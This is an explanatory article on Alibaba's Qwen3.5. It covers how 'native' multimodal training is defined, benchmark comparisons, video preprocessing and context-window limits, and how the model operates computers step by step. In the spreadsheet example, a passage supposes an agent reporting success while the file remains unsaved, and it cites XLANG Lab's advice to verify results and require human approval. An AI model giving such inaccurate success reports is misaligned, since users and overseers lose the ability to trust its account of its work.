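Alibaba calls Qwen3.5 "native" because of the timing of its training, not because it is a single network with no separate part for images. The model card classifies it as a "Causal Language Model with Vision Encoder" and includes a setting that skips the encoder to free up memory for people who only need text.

The vision encoder probably wasn't trained from scratch either. Han and colleagues took the encoder for Qwen3.5-Omni from Qwen3.5, and they list it as SigLIP2, an existing encoder that Qwen3-VL also used. They may mean only SigLIP2's design, in which case Alibaba could have trained new weights, but reusing a trained encoder would have been simpler.

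Researchers disagree on what "native" and "early fusion" mean. Shukor and colleagues reserve "native" for models trained from scratch on all kinds of input, without a pre-trained language model or vision encoder. They define early fusion by architecture, with image patches going almost directly into the main network. They classify a model with a separate encoder as late fusion, even if all its parts were trained together from the start.

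*Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (Liew, Suzuki and Tokui, 2026) uses "early fusion" and "late fusion" to describe when images enter training. In early fusion, the model trains on images from the first step, though it may have a pre-trained encoder. In late fusion, images are added to a language model that has already trained on text.

In *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, An, Lu and colleagues (2026) use a middle category, mid-fusion, for models with separate encoders that feed a joint network. They count these models as native and include Qwen3-VL and Kimi K2.5 among them, so by their definition Alibaba's previous model was native too. In *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation*, Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi (2026) define early fusion as using a pre-trained encoder whose output joins the text before the first layer. This is close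 to what Shukor and colleagues call late fusion. Hoche and colleagues also list "Qwen models" as native and Qwen-VL as early fusion, so even within one paper it is unclear where the family belongs.

| Definition | Native | Early fusion | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shukor and colleagues | All parts trained from scratch on all inputs | Almost no parts specific to images | Late fusion; native only if the encoder also started from scratch |
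| Liew and colleagues | Images from the first training step | The same | Both, if Alibaba mixed in images from the start |
| An and colleagues | A joint network, with or without separate encoders | No separate encoders | Native, mid-fusion |
| Hoche and colleagues | Patches enter through a simple linear step; trained from scratch | A pre-trained encoder, joined before the first layer | Early fusion if the encoder was pre-trained; not native |

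The definition by Liew and colleagues is the closest to Alibaba's usage, but it depends on how early joint training began, which Alibaba hasn't published. "Early" could mean from the first step or after several trillion tokens of text. Alibaba's label doesn't settle this, because the company has also applied it to a model built in stages. Han and colleagues describe Qwen3.5-Omni as "natively pretrained", but they started from the finished Qwen3.5 language model and kept it frozen while they trained the vision and audio encoders.

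Qwen3.5 most likely has a separate encoder, perhaps pre-trained, attached to a language network that learned from text and images together for most of its training. That would be a real change from Qwen3-VL's training schedule, but images pass through the model in much the same way as before.

### Comparisons with other models

Alibaba Cloud compares the base version of Qwen3.5, before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with four other base models: Qwen3-235B-A22B, GLM-4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2. Qwen3.5 leads on 17 of 18 tests and ties on the other. On SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, it scores 57.96 against 44.86 for the next-best model, and on a test of repairing software it scores 43.26 against 34.67. On MMLU, an older knowledge test, it leads by only half a point.

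All 18 tests cover language, mathematics and code. A reasonable worry about joint training is that it produces a weak text model, and the results are good evidence that Alibaba avoided this. They can't show that the images helped, because Qwen3.5 also had more data, stricter filtering and a new architecture, and Alibaba has not published results for an otherwise identical model trained only on text. The team also claims that the base model matches Qwen3-Max-Base, but its table does not include that model.

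For vision, Alibaba compares the finished Qwen3.5 with the largest Qwen3-VL. The score rises from 80.6 to 85.0 on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, and from 74.6 to 88.6 on MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams. The gain is smaller on RealWorldQA, which uses everyday photographs, where the score rises from 81.3 to 83.9. If joint training had mainly improved visual perception, one might expect a larger gain on the photographs. The results are at least as consistent with better reasoning, and the Qwen team credits reinforcement learning with most of the improvement after initial training.

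Bazi and colleagues, in an outside comparison, tested smaller models from the two families on CDVQA, a collection of 2,968 pairs of aerial photographs that show the same place at two times. Its questions ask, for example, whether the built-up area has grown or which kind of land cover changed most. The researchers fine-tuned every model on 65,967 questions and then ran it on two official test sets.

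They used LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, a cheap form of fine-tuning. It freezes the original parameters and trains a small correction to selected matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, a correction of rank 16, which Bazi and colleagues used, consists of two thin matrices with 131,072 numbers between them, in place of 16.8 million. They applied the corrections only to the attention matrices of the language network and left the vision encoder and merger frozen. The percentages of correct answers were:

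| Size | Qwen3-VL, test 1 | Qwen3.5, test 1 | Qwen3-VL, test 2 | Qwen3.5, test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 73.85 | 74.74 | 65.38 | 70.94 |
| 4B | 74.08 | 74.22 | 69.33 | 69.71 |
| 8B / 9B | 73.47 | 74.05 | 68.29 | 69.44 |

Qwen3.5 is ahead in all six comparisons, and Bazi and colleagues conclude that native models are more effective for this task. But the only large gap is 5.6 points, between the 2B models on test 2, and much of it comes from an unusually poor result for Qwen3-VL-2B. The other five gaps average about 0.6 points. The researchers report one figure for each model and no spread over repeated runs, so the smallest gaps could be due to chance.

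Even a large, consistent gap between the two families would not show that joint training caused it, because they also differ in their training data, language networks, post-training and use of DeepStack. In fine-tuning, the same LoRA rule also trained fewer parameters in Qwen3.5, which has fewer full-attention layers. It trained 10.91 million in the 2B model, compared with 17.43 million in Qwen3-VL-2B, and 29.10 million compared with 66.00 million at the largest size. Training fewer parameters may have held Qwen3.5 back, or it may have kept it from overfitting the training questions. The study is still useful to someone choosing a small model for aerial photographs.

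### Controlled studies of when to add images

Isolating that effect requires training models that differ only in when or how images come in. Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models, most with 300 million to 4 billion active parameters. They mainly compared models with and without a separate vision encoder, all trained from scratch. They measured loss, which is lower when a model better predicts material it hasn't seen. Models without an encoder did slightly better at small sizes, and the difference almost vanished at larger ones. After fine-tuning at 1.5 billion parameters, the average score on image questions was 47.6 without an encoder and 46.8 with one.

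This result has little bearing on Qwen3.5, which kept its encoder, though it is often relevant to arguments about "early fusion". In a smaller but more relevant experiment in the same paper, Shukor and colleagues compared training from scratch on mixed data with continuing from a language model that had already seen more than 2 trillion tokens of text. The model trained from scratch caught up on image captions after fewer than 100 billion tokens, but needed up to a trillion to catch up on text and on documents with images. Joint training therefore takes less compute for a developer starting with nothing, but a company that already has a good language model, as Alibaba did, may still use less compute by adding images to it.

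Liew and colleagues ran the experiment that best fits Alibaba's claim. They used a SigLIP2 encoder, fixed the total amount of text and captioned images at 56 billion tokens, and varied only the timing. In the early schedule, captions made up 45 per cent of the material throughout. In the later schedules, the model trained on text alone for a while and then on a mixture with a higher share of captions. These are some of the results for models with a billion parameters:

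| Text-only steps | Captions in the mixture | Text loss | Caption loss | MME (higher is better) | DocVQA (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 3.03 | 0.97 | 0.706 | 3.10 |
| 24,000 | 78% | 3.16 | 0.90 | 0.709 | 2.67 |
| 32,000 | 100% | 5.85 | 0.87 | 0.684 | 2.80 |

Early fusion was better for text, and late fusion was better for predicting captions. The last row is an extreme case. A model trained only on captions at the end loses much of its language ability, which developers avoid by keeping some text in the mixture. Qwen3-VL's training was more like the middle row, where text got worse by a modest 0.13.

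The advantage of late fusion on captions shrinks as models grow. Liew and colleagues estimate that it falls with the square root of model size,

$$\text{caption advantage} \propto N^{-0.5},$$

where *N* is the number of parameters. Going from 300 million to a billion should therefore reduce it by about 45 per cent, and the measured gap fell by 40 per cent, from 0.159 to 0.095. The cost to text stayed about the same. From this they conclude that early fusion is the better choice for large models.

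They also argue that the lower caption loss brings no real benefit on vision tests. This holds for MME, a broad test of image understanding, where the first two schedules scored almost the same. The argument is less convincing for DocVQA, a test on scanned documents, where the billion-parameter models did better with later fusion. That exception matters for a model that people will use to read documents and screens.

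The two studies agree that a developer can train on text and images together without a large loss of quality. They agree on little else, partly because they use "early fusion" to mean different things. Their models are also much smaller than Qwen3.5, and Liew and colleagues checked their formula only up to 3.5 billion parameters. The balance could be different for Qwen3.5, which has 397 billion parameters, a mixture-of-experts design and far more training data.

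Neither study gives much support to the idea that images make a model better at language. Liew and colleagues estimated that, for learning text, a token from captioned images was worth 0.44 of a text token, and one from a document with images 0.77. If something similar holds at Alibaba's scale, Qwen3.5's strong text scores are more likely to come from better text data and a longer training run than from the images.

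## February 2026: how Qwen3.5 takes in two hours of video

Suppose a user gives Qwen3.5 a two-hour recording of a football match, at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, and asks in which minute the visiting team equalised. Joint training may have improved the model's knowledge of football, but it did not enlarge the context window, so ordinary software has to reduce the recording to a few hundred or a few thousand small pictures before the network receives it. The quality of the answer depends heavily on that software's settings, and the defaults suit short clips better than whole matches.

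### From a file to visual tokens

Hugging Face (2025) distributes the code that prepares videos for Qwen3-VL. Qwen3.5 seems to use the same code, because a settings file for a smaller Qwen3.5 model, Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5-9B / video_preprocessor_config.json*, specifies the same video processor.

The code first picks frames at even intervals across the recording. At the default rate of two per second, the match would yield 14,400 frames. The code then shrinks the frames until their total number of pixels is within a fixed limit. It rounds the height and width down to multiples of 32 pixels and groups the frames in pairs, repeating the last frame if the number is odd.

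With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, merged two by two, one visual token covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels in two successive frames. For *T* frames of height *H* and width *W*,

$$\text{visual tokens} = \frac{T}{2}\times\frac{H}{32}\times\frac{W}{32} = \frac{THW}{2048}$$

The budget limits *THW*, so dividing the budget by 2,048 gives the maximum number of visual tokens a video can use. Once a video reaches the budget, adding frames only makes every frame smaller.

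vLLM, a widely used program for running language models on servers, then adds the time labels. It averages the times of the two frames in a pair and writes the result as text before the pair's visual tokens. If the frames come from 2,460 and 2,461 seconds into the recording, the label is "2460.5 seconds". vLLM also puts one marker before the visual tokens and another after them. The user's question joins the same sequence, and the model starts to write its answer. If it recognises the equaliser in that pair, it can use the label to place the goal 41 minutes into the recording.

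### Fitting the match into the window

For videos around an hour long or more, Qwen recommends a budget of 469,762,048 pixels. At 2,048 pixels per token, that is 229,376 visual tokens (224K, where K is 1,024). vLLM's *Qwen3.5 & Qwen3.6 Usage Guide* gives the same calculation. A video that used the whole budget would leave 32,768 tokens of the standard 262,144-token window, exactly the output length Qwen recommends allowing for most queries. Reserving that much for output would leave no room for the question or the time labels.

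At two frames a second, the match has 7,200 pairs of frames, so each pair can have about 32 visual tokens. That corresponds to frames of roughly 240 by 135 pixels. Rounding down gives frames of 224 by 128 pixels and 28 tokens per pair. The whole match then comes to 201,600 visual tokens, which appears to fit.

The football match doesn't fit in the window once labels and markers are counted. In September 2025, ywang96 (2025), a contributor to vLLM, calculated that a Qwen3-VL video of 24,576 frames takes up 148,634 tokens when the frames are as small as possible. Each of the video's 12,288 frame pairs then takes up one visual token, so the other 136,346 tokens must be labels and markers, about 11 per pair. The total matches exactly if every digit in a label takes up one token. By the same count, the football match needs 78,090 tokens for labels and markers, which brings it to 279,690, about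 17,500 more than the window holds.

Two hours of video at two frames a second therefore doesn't fit into Qwen3.5's standard window with the recommended budget. Qwen3.5 has a larger vocabulary than Qwen3-VL and might encode the labels more compactly, but they would have to take up only about eight tokens per pair of frames for the video alone to fit, without a question or an answer. The user could also shrink the frames further, to about 192 by 96 pixels, or sample fewer of them.

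The table has the results for one and two frames a second. The rows for the extended window assume that the user also quadruples the pixel budget.

| Frames per second | Window | Frame size | Visual tokens per pair | Labels and markers | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 262,144 | 224 × 128 | 28 | 78,090 | 279,690 (too long) |
| 1 | 262,144 | 320 × 160 | 50 | 39,045 | 219,045 |
| 2 | 1,010,000 | 480 × 256 | 120 | 78,090 | 942,090 |
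| 1 | 1,010,000 | 672 × 352 | 231 | 39,045 | 870,645 |

One frame a second fits into the standard window and leaves about 43,000 tokens for the question, the reasoning and the answer, but each frame is only 320 by 160 pixels. Digits in the on-screen score that are 40 pixels high in the original shrink to about 6 pixels, which is barely legible. In the last row they are 13 pixels high. The 320 by 160 frames are also slightly squashed because the code rounds height and width separately.

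Trimming the video helps far more than changing any of these settings. If the user knows which ten minutes contain the goal and submits only those, the recommended budget allows two frames a second at 832 by 448 pixels. Each pair of frames then has 364 visual tokens instead of 28.

### The limit of 768 frames

Most users will get fewer frames than the table shows, because the Hugging Face code also limits the number of frames to 768 when it samples by rate. Settings for a fine-tuned Qwen3.5 model on GitCode, a Chinese code-hosting site, include the same limit. At two frames a second, a video reaches it after 6 minutes and 24 seconds. The code still takes 768 frames from a longer video but spaces them further apart, so it takes one frame every 9.4 seconds from the football match.

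The default pixel budget is also small. It is 25,165,824 pixels, or 12,288 visual tokens, for Qwen3.5-9B, and probably the same for the flagship. With this budget, the match is reduced to 768 frames of 224 by 128 pixels and takes up about 15,000 tokens including labels, less than 6 per cent of the window. Qwen describes the default as conservative, chosen to make text and images run efficiently.

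Qwen also writes on the model card that the larger budget will "enable higher frame-rate sampling for hour-scale videos". In the Hugging Face code, it does so only if the user changes the frame limit too. A user who raises the budget alone gets the same 768 frames at 1,024 by 576 pixels. The code skips the limit if the user asks for a specific number of frames instead of a rate. In vLLM, users can pick their own rate only if the person running the server has chosen a start-up setting that passes on every frame, and the 768-frame limit still applies.

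Whether fewer, sharper frames are worse depends on the question. For the question about the equaliser, 768 sharp frames may well be the best choice, because most broadcasts show the score and the match clock almost continuously. The model only needs to find the first frame in which the score is level again and read the clock. The same frames are nearly useless if the user asks who passed the ball to the scorer, because the pass lasts a second or two and will usually fall between frames.

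Wide spacing also makes merging frames in pairs less effective. Merging works well when the two frames are half a second apart, since most of the picture stays the same. When they are 9.4 seconds apart, one may show the goalkeeper and the other a substitute warming up, and every visual token has to represent part of both. The pair's time label is the average of the two times, when the video may have shown neither scene. None of the launch documents includes a test of how much this reduces accuracy.

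### The position settings and YaRN

The longer window depends on changing how the model encodes positions. Qwen3.5 applies RoPE to 64 numbers in each query and key, rotating them as 32 pairs. The configuration on Qwen's card assigns 11 pairs to time, 11 to height and 10 to width, interleaves them, and sets β, the constant that determines how fast each pair rotates, to 10 million.

If the model assigns the dials in that order, the slowest one for time takes about 23 million positions to complete a turn, far more than even the longest film would use. In the original M-RoPE, the slowest one takes about 160.

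Very slow dials cause a different problem in long inputs. Over 262,144 positions they complete only part of a turn, so the model has never processed the angles that lie beyond. At position 900,000, a slow dial would be at an angle that did not occur in training at the standard length. YaRN avoids this by slowing some of the dials. It replaces the speed θ of dial *n* with

$$\theta'_n = \gamma_n\theta_n + (1-\gamma_n)\frac{\theta_n}{s}$$

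where *s* is the factor by which the window grows, 4 in Qwen's example. The weight γ is 1 for fast dials, which keep their speed, and 0 for slow ones, which run at a quarter of it. YaRN normally counts a dial as fast if it completes at least 32 turns within the original window and as slow if it completes less than one. By that rule, Qwen3.5's 15 fastest dials stay as they are, the next 7 slow down partly and the last 10 slow down fully.

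A slow dial then reaches the same angle at position 1,048,576 that it used to reach at 262,144, so its angles stay within the range covered in training. The fast dials don't need slowing because they have already passed through every angle many times. Slowing them would also make neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart.

YaRN reduces accuracy on shorter inputs. The main open-source programs use a fixed factor, so a server with YaRN switched on applies the same factor to a one-page letter as to a film. Between two tokens 4,000 positions apart, the slow dials then turn only as far as they would normally turn over 1,000 positions. Qwen therefore advises switching YaRN on only for long inputs and matching the factor to their length, such as a factor of 2 for inputs of around 524,288 tokens. It doesn't report how much accuracy drops on short inputs.

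Video may need less stretching than text of the same length. M-RoPE advances the position number by the longer side of a picture's grid, not its token count. In the table's third row, each pair has a 15 by 8 grid, so its 120 visual tokens take only 15 positions, and the label and markers add 11 more. If Qwen3.5 numbers its frames the way Qwen2-VL did, restarting after each label, the match's 942,090 tokens end near position 187,000, which is still within the original range.

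A factor of 4 may therefore be more than a film requires, and a user with long videos could reasonably try 2 first. But staying within the familiar range of positions doesn't guarantee good answers, because the model still has to find the relevant tokens among nearly four times as many as its standard window holds.

### How much memory the match takes up

The full-attention layers store their keys and values in the attention cache, which grows with the length of the input. Each of Qwen3.5's 15 full-attention layers has two sets of keys and values, with 256 numbers in each key and each value. At two bytes a number, one token needs

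$$15 \times 2 \times 256 \times 2 \times 2 = 30{,}720 \text{ bytes}$$

where one of the last two factors stands for key and value and the other for the two bytes. A full window of 262,144 tokens takes up about 8 gigabytes, and 1,010,000 tokens take up about 31. If all 60 layers used full attention of this kind, the figures would be 32 and 124 gigabytes. The fixed-size memories of the 45 Gated DeltaNet layers need only about 94 megabytes between them at the same precision.

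The real total can be higher because Qwen's sample commands split the model over eight processors, and there are only two sets of keys and values. The usual method gives each processor one complete set, so the server holds four copies of each. A full standard window then takes up about 32 gigabytes across the eight processors. That is much less than the 794 gigabytes of weights, but it limits how many long videos a server can handle at once.

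Computation grows faster than memory as the input gets longer. In the full-attention layers, an input of 1,010,000 tokens needs about 15 times as many comparisons as one of 262,144. The user has to wait for these comparisons before the first word of the answer appears. If the user then asks a second question about the same match, the server can in principle reuse the earlier work. vLLM supports this for Qwen3.5, but describes part of that support as experimental.

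### What the launch scores measured

Alibaba Cloud published scores on six video tests at the launch. Three of them bear most directly on long videos: Video-MME, MLVU and LVBench.

Video-MME has 900 videos and 2,700 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The videos last from 11 seconds to an hour, and a third are longer than half an hour. Some questions ask about an object or a line of text on the screen, and others require counting or following a chain of events. Testers can run it with or without subtitles.

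MLVU's videos run from three minutes to two hours and average about 15 minutes. Its tasks include identifying a video's topic, spotting an unusual event, answering questions about the plot, counting how often an action occurs and putting actions in order. In one task, the model answers a question about a short clip hidden in a longer video. Alibaba reports the average score over the multiple-choice tasks.

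LVBench has the longest videos of the three. Its 103 videos each run at least half an hour and average 68 minutes. It has 1,549 multiple-choice questions about when or why something happened, who was involved, or what a longer stretch was about.

Few of these videos come close to two hours, and none in Video-MME do. For the other tests, the average length limits how many videos can last two hours. If every MLVU video lasts at least three minutes and the average is 15, no more than about one in nine can. By the same reasoning, at most 43 of LVBench's 103 videos can, and the real number is probably much lower, since reaching 43 would require almost all the others to last exactly half an hour.

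These were the scores:

| Test | Qwen3-VL | Qwen3.5 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME, with subtitles | 83.8 | 87.5 | 87.4 | 86.0 | 77.6 | 88.4 |
| Video-MME, without | 79.0 | 83.7 | 83.2 | 85.8 | 81.4 | 87.7 |
| MLVU | 83.8 | 86.7 | 85.0 | 85.6 | 81.7 | 83.0 |
| LVBench | 63.6 | 75.5 | 75.9 | 73.7 | 57.3 | 76.2 |

Qwen3.5's largest gain over Qwen3-VL was 11.9 points on LVBench, the test with the longest videos. Alibaba compared it with the version of Qwen3-VL that reasons at length before answering, but the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* gives a higher LVBench score, 67.7, for the version without extended reasoning. Against that version, the gain is still a substantial 7.8 points. On MLVU, the better of the two versions scored 84.3, so Qwen3.5 gained only 2.4 points.

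Qwen3.5 was among the leading models on video benchmarks but not clearly ahead. LVBench has only 1,549 questions, so chance alone can easily shift a score by a point, and Qwen3.5, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were effectively level on it. Qwen3.5 had the highest score on MLVU, while Gemini 3 Pro led on both versions of Video-MME. In February 2026, these were strong results for a model with downloadable weights. Qwen3.5 still got about a quarter of the LVBench questions wrong, compared with three quarters for random guessing.

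The comparison with rivals also depends on how many frames each model received. For Qwen3-VL, the team sampled most videos at two frames a second, up to 2,048 frames and 224K visual tokens. It capped Gemini 2.5 Pro at 512 frames, GPT-5 at 256 and Claude Opus 4.1 at 100. The team cited limited resources and restrictions in the companies' interfaces, and acknowledged that the comparison might not be entirely fair. At these limits, Qwen3-VL received one frame for every 2 seconds of an average-length LVBench video, while Claude received one for every 41 seconds.

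Alibaba hasn't published the frame counts behind the Qwen3.5 table, so the same imbalance may affect it. Oddly, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 3.8 points lower on Video-MME with subtitles than without them. Subtitles should not make the questions harder, so the two runs may have differed in some other way. Claude's low score on LVBench is therefore weak evidence about how well it understands long videos.

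If the team tested Qwen3.5 with the same settings as Qwen3-VL, the scores also come from a setup that few users will have. It allows up to 2,048 frames, more than two and a half times the default, and 224K visual tokens, almost 19 times the default budget of Qwen3.5-9B. Someone who runs the model with its default settings should expect lower scores on long videos.

### No two-hour test of Qwen3.5

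Alibaba published no test on two-hour videos with its launch claim, and it doesn't seem to have published one for Qwen3.5 since. The closest evidence is Qwen3-VL's score of 99.5 per cent on the two-hour needle test. Qwen3.5 may well match that, given its better scores on shorter videos, but it has a different architecture, in which three quarters of the layers compress earlier input.

Alibaba promises "analysis and summarization", and a summary needs much less detail than an answer about a single moment. From one frame every few seconds, a model could plausibly report that the home team scored early, lost a player and conceded late. Two hours of video at one frame a second fits into the standard window, which supports the claim for summaries but is no reason to expect the model to catch a brief foul or read the name on a shirt.

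### Sound, file details and hosts

On NVIDIA's site, Qwen3.5 accepts video files in MP4 or WebM format but processes only the images, not the sound. In the football example, the commentator probably names the scorer within seconds, but the model doesn't receive the commentary.

A transcript can make up for part of this. On Video-MME, subtitles raised Qwen3.5's score from 83.7 to 87.5, or about 100 more correct answers out of 2,700. Two hours of continuous speech at 150 words a minute is 18,000 words, or perhaps 25,000 tokens. The standard window would still hold both the transcript and the match sampled at one frame a second, but would leave only about 18,000 tokens for reasoning and the answer. A transcript also leaves out crowd noise, the referee's whistle and tone of voice.

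A frame rate missing from the video file can cause errors that are hard to notice. If the Hugging Face code does not receive the rate, it assumes 24 frames a second. For a recording made at 30, every time label is then a quarter too high, so the model might correctly identify a goal 40 minutes in but report it at 50 minutes.

Companies that host the model can also set their own limits on video length, file size and number of frames. These limits can be well below what the model can handle, so a particular service may not accept the two hours given in the press release. Before uploading a long recording, users can check the host's current documentation, including Alibaba's own for Model Studio, and find out how many frames the service samples. If the file is too large, they can reduce a high-definition recording to 640 by 360 pixels without losing much at one frame a second in the standard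 window, because preprocessing would shrink the frames to half that width anyway.

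## February 2026: how Qwen3.5 operates phones and computers

The hard part of operating a computer is that Qwen3.5 must make a dozen or more correct decisions in a row, each about a screen that the previous decision has changed. The size of the context window is rarely the obstacle, because a screenshot takes up far less of it than a two-hour film.

### The loop

Suppose a user has a spreadsheet open and writes "Rename this sheet to Budget and save the file". The harness sends the model this instruction with a list of permitted actions and a screenshot. Qwen3.5 writes some reasoning and then one action, such as a right click at certain coordinates. The harness checks that the action is on the list, converts the coordinates into screen pixels and performs the click. It then waits for the screen to update, takes a new screenshot, adds it to the history and calls the model again. The run ends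 when the model writes an action that ends the task or the harness reaches its step limit.

Between calls, the model retains only what the harness puts back into the prompt. A click that misses its target by ten pixels produces the same output as one that hits, so the model can detect the mistake only from the next screenshot.

### Actions and coordinates

The list of actions is part of the prompt, so developers can write their own. The launch post has no list for Qwen3.5. A detailed one from the same company is in Alibaba Cloud's *GUI-Plus*, the guide to a separate model that Alibaba sells for operating screens. The current version of that model carries the date 26 February 2026, ten days after the release of Qwen3.5. Its recommended prompts allow these actions:

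| Purpose | Desktop | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing | Move the mouse; left, right, middle, double or triple click | Tap, long press |
| Moving content | Drag, scroll up or down, scroll sideways | Swipe |
| Typing | Type text, press keys | Type text, press keys, press Back, Home, Menu or Enter |
| Starting an app | No separate action | Open an app |
| Pausing | Wait, ask the user to deal with a blocking window | The same |
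| Finishing | Give an answer, end with success or failure | The same |

The phone agent can open an app directly, but the desktop agent has to click the app's icon because the prompt gives it no applications menu or terminal. Both agents can hand over to the user when a window blocks them, which would be sensible at a login screen.

The prompt describes every screen as 1,000 by 1,000 units, whatever its real size. Qwen's *Analyze images and videos*, a guide for developers, gives a coordinate range of 0 to 999 for Qwen3-VL but doesn't specify one for Qwen3.5. A later model, Qwen-CUA, provides better evidence. The Qwen team released it in August 2026 with XLANG Lab, a research group that builds computer-use agents and tests. It has the same architecture and size as Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, and its model card, XLANG Lab's *Qwen-CUA*, also specifies a grid from 0 to 999.

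Qwen3.5 very probably uses this scale too. A developer can check by asking it to locate a button in the bottom right corner of a 1,920 by 1,080 screenshot. An answer near (990, 990) means the model uses relative units, and one near (1900, 1070) means it uses pixels.

The two guides format actions differently. GUI-Plus writes each action as JSON, a common notation for structured data, while Qwen-CUA uses XML-style tags, with separate tags for the action type and the coordinates. Qwen's recommended command for tool use starts the server with a parser for the tag format, so Qwen3.5 probably tends to use the tags. A harness set up for the wrong format can fail to parse a correct click and reject it.

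### One task in six steps

The table shows how a run of the spreadsheet task might go in LibreOffice, a free office suite, on a 1,920 by 1,080 screen. The harness multiplies the horizontal coordinate by 1.92 and the vertical one by 1.08.

| Step | Screenshot | Model's reasoning, in brief | Model's action | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A spreadsheet with a tab named "Sheet1" | The tab's menu should have a rename command | Right click at (62, 948) | Right-clicks at pixel (119, 1024) |
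| 2 | An open menu above the tab | "Rename Sheet" is the right entry | Left click at (95, 801) | Clicks at pixel (182, 865) |
| 3 | A box with "Sheet1" selected | Typing will replace the old name | Type "Budget" | Sends six keystrokes |
| 4 | A box with "Budget" in it | The name is correct, so confirm it | Left click at (545, 560) | Clicks "OK" at pixel (1046, 605) |
| 5 | A tab named "Budget" | The file still needs saving | Press Ctrl and S | Presses both keys |
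| 6 | The spreadsheet with no open boxes | Both parts of the task are complete | End with success | Stops the run |

Only three of the six steps require coordinates. The others depend on knowing how the program works and what remains to be done. In step 3, for instance, the model has to recognise that the old name is selected and so doesn't need to be deleted before typing.

If the spreadsheet were an Excel file, LibreOffice would normally respond to step 5 by asking whether to keep that format. A model that overlooked the question would report success in the last step although the file was still unsaved. XLANG Lab warns users of Qwen-CUA that a report of success does not prove that the task succeeded, and advises them to check the final state independently. It also recommends that the harness ask for a person's approval before payments, uploads and other consequential steps.

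### What the screenshots cost

Each visual token covers 32 by 32 pixels of a screenshot, as it does in a video frame. According to Qwen's guide, the software first rounds both sides to multiples of 32, so a height of 1,080 becomes 1,088. A 1,920 by 1,080 screenshot produces 60 × 34 = 2,040 visual tokens, plus a marker at each end, for 2,042 tokens. The six screenshots in the spreadsheet task use 12,252 tokens, less than 5 per cent of the standard window.

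Long tasks are harder to fit, because a hundred screenshots of this size take up 204,200 tokens and leave about 58,000 for everything else. The harness described in *Qwen-CUA* (Lu, Bai and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the August model, therefore sends at most 20 screenshots at a time, or 40,840 tokens. When the history reaches 21 screenshots, the harness replaces the oldest ten with a short text placeholder but keeps the model's reasoning and actions from those steps.

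Removing ten screenshots at once saves computation, because a server can reuse its earlier work on a prompt only up to the first change. If the harness dropped one old screenshot at every step, that change would always be near the beginning, and the server would have to process almost the whole history again each time. Removing ten at once means this happens only once every ten steps. Alibaba hasn't published how many screenshots the harness kept when it tested Qwen3.5.

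Screenshots from high-resolution monitors can lose detail because Alibaba's hosted service, by default, shrinks any image of more than 2,621,440 pixels. A screenshot of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels shrinks to 2,144 by 1,184 and uses 2,481 tokens, and an icon 24 pixels wide shrinks to about 13. Users can switch on a high-resolution setting that keeps the original detail but uses 8,162 tokens per screenshot.

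The coordinate scale's units are almost four pixels wide on that monitor, so rounding moves a click by about two pixels at most, and a click aimed at the middle of a 24-pixel icon would still hit it. If the model misses small icons on a large monitor, the shrinking is a more likely cause than the scale.

### How the three tests work

Alibaba published results on three tests of the visual agent: ScreenSpot-Pro, OSWorld-Verified and AndroidWorld.

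ScreenSpot-Pro tests only grounding. It has 1,581 items from 23 programs, including professional software for engineering, design and programming. Each item pairs a high-resolution screenshot with an instruction that refers to one element, such as a tool in a crowded toolbar. The model answers with a location, which counts as correct if it falls inside the box annotators drew around the element. The model doesn't have to carry out the click or decide what to do next.

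The targets cover about 0.07 per cent of the image on average, equivalent to a square 76 pixels wide on a 3,840 by 2,160 screenshot. That width is about 20 units on the coordinate scale, so a typical error on this test comes from choosing the wrong element or misjudging its position, not from rounding.

OSWorld-Verified tests whole tasks on a working desktop. According to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, the set has 369 tasks, or 361 without the eight that depend on Google Drive. Lu and colleagues used a version with 360. Of these, 93 involve several applications, 94 involve spreadsheets or slides, and 46 take place in the Chrome browser. The rest cover word processing, e-mail, photo editing, video playback, programming and system settings.

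XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes some of the tasks. In one, the agent has to copy a screenshot from the desktop into a document at the cursor. In another, it has to join two data files. A script then checks the resulting file or setting, not the steps the agent took. The instruction for joining the files doesn't specify what to do with the second header row, so the script accepts any reasonable way of handling it.

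Another 32 of the 360 tasks are impossible, for example because the program lacks the necessary feature. The agent passes these by recognising the problem and declaring failure. An agent that immediately declared failure on every task would therefore score about 9 per cent.

"Verified" refers to a July 2025 repair of the original OSWorld. About ten people spent two months working on about 300 reported faults. Websites had changed their layout or started blocking automated visitors, some instructions were ambiguous, and some scripts rejected correct solutions. The best system at the time scored 60.76 per cent. XLANG Lab's estimate of human performance, about 72 per cent, comes from its original study, before the repairs.

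AndroidWorld has 116 tasks in 20 apps on an emulated Android phone. The agent might have to text a given message to a given number, or add an appointment to a calendar. The software fills in details such as names, numbers and dates at random, so an agent can't pass by repeating a memorised sequence of taps. To check the result, the software reads the phone's internal data, for example to find a sent message with the right words and recipient.

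### The launch scores

Alibaba Cloud reported these percentages, with dashes where it gave no score:

| Test | Qwen3-VL | Qwen3.5 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 62.0 | 65.6 | – | – | 45.7 | 72.7 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 38.1 | 62.2 | 63.3 | 38.2 | 66.3 | – |
| AndroidWorld | 63.7 | 66.8 | – | – | – | – |

Qwen3.5 was competitive at operating desktop computers in February 2026. It trailed Claude Opus 4.5 by 4.1 points, or about 15 tasks. It trailed Kimi K2.5 by only about four tasks, a gap that could easily be due to chance. It would have narrowly beaten the best system of July 2025, but was about ten points below the estimated human score. Gemini 3 Pro was clearly ahead of it on ScreenSpot-Pro.

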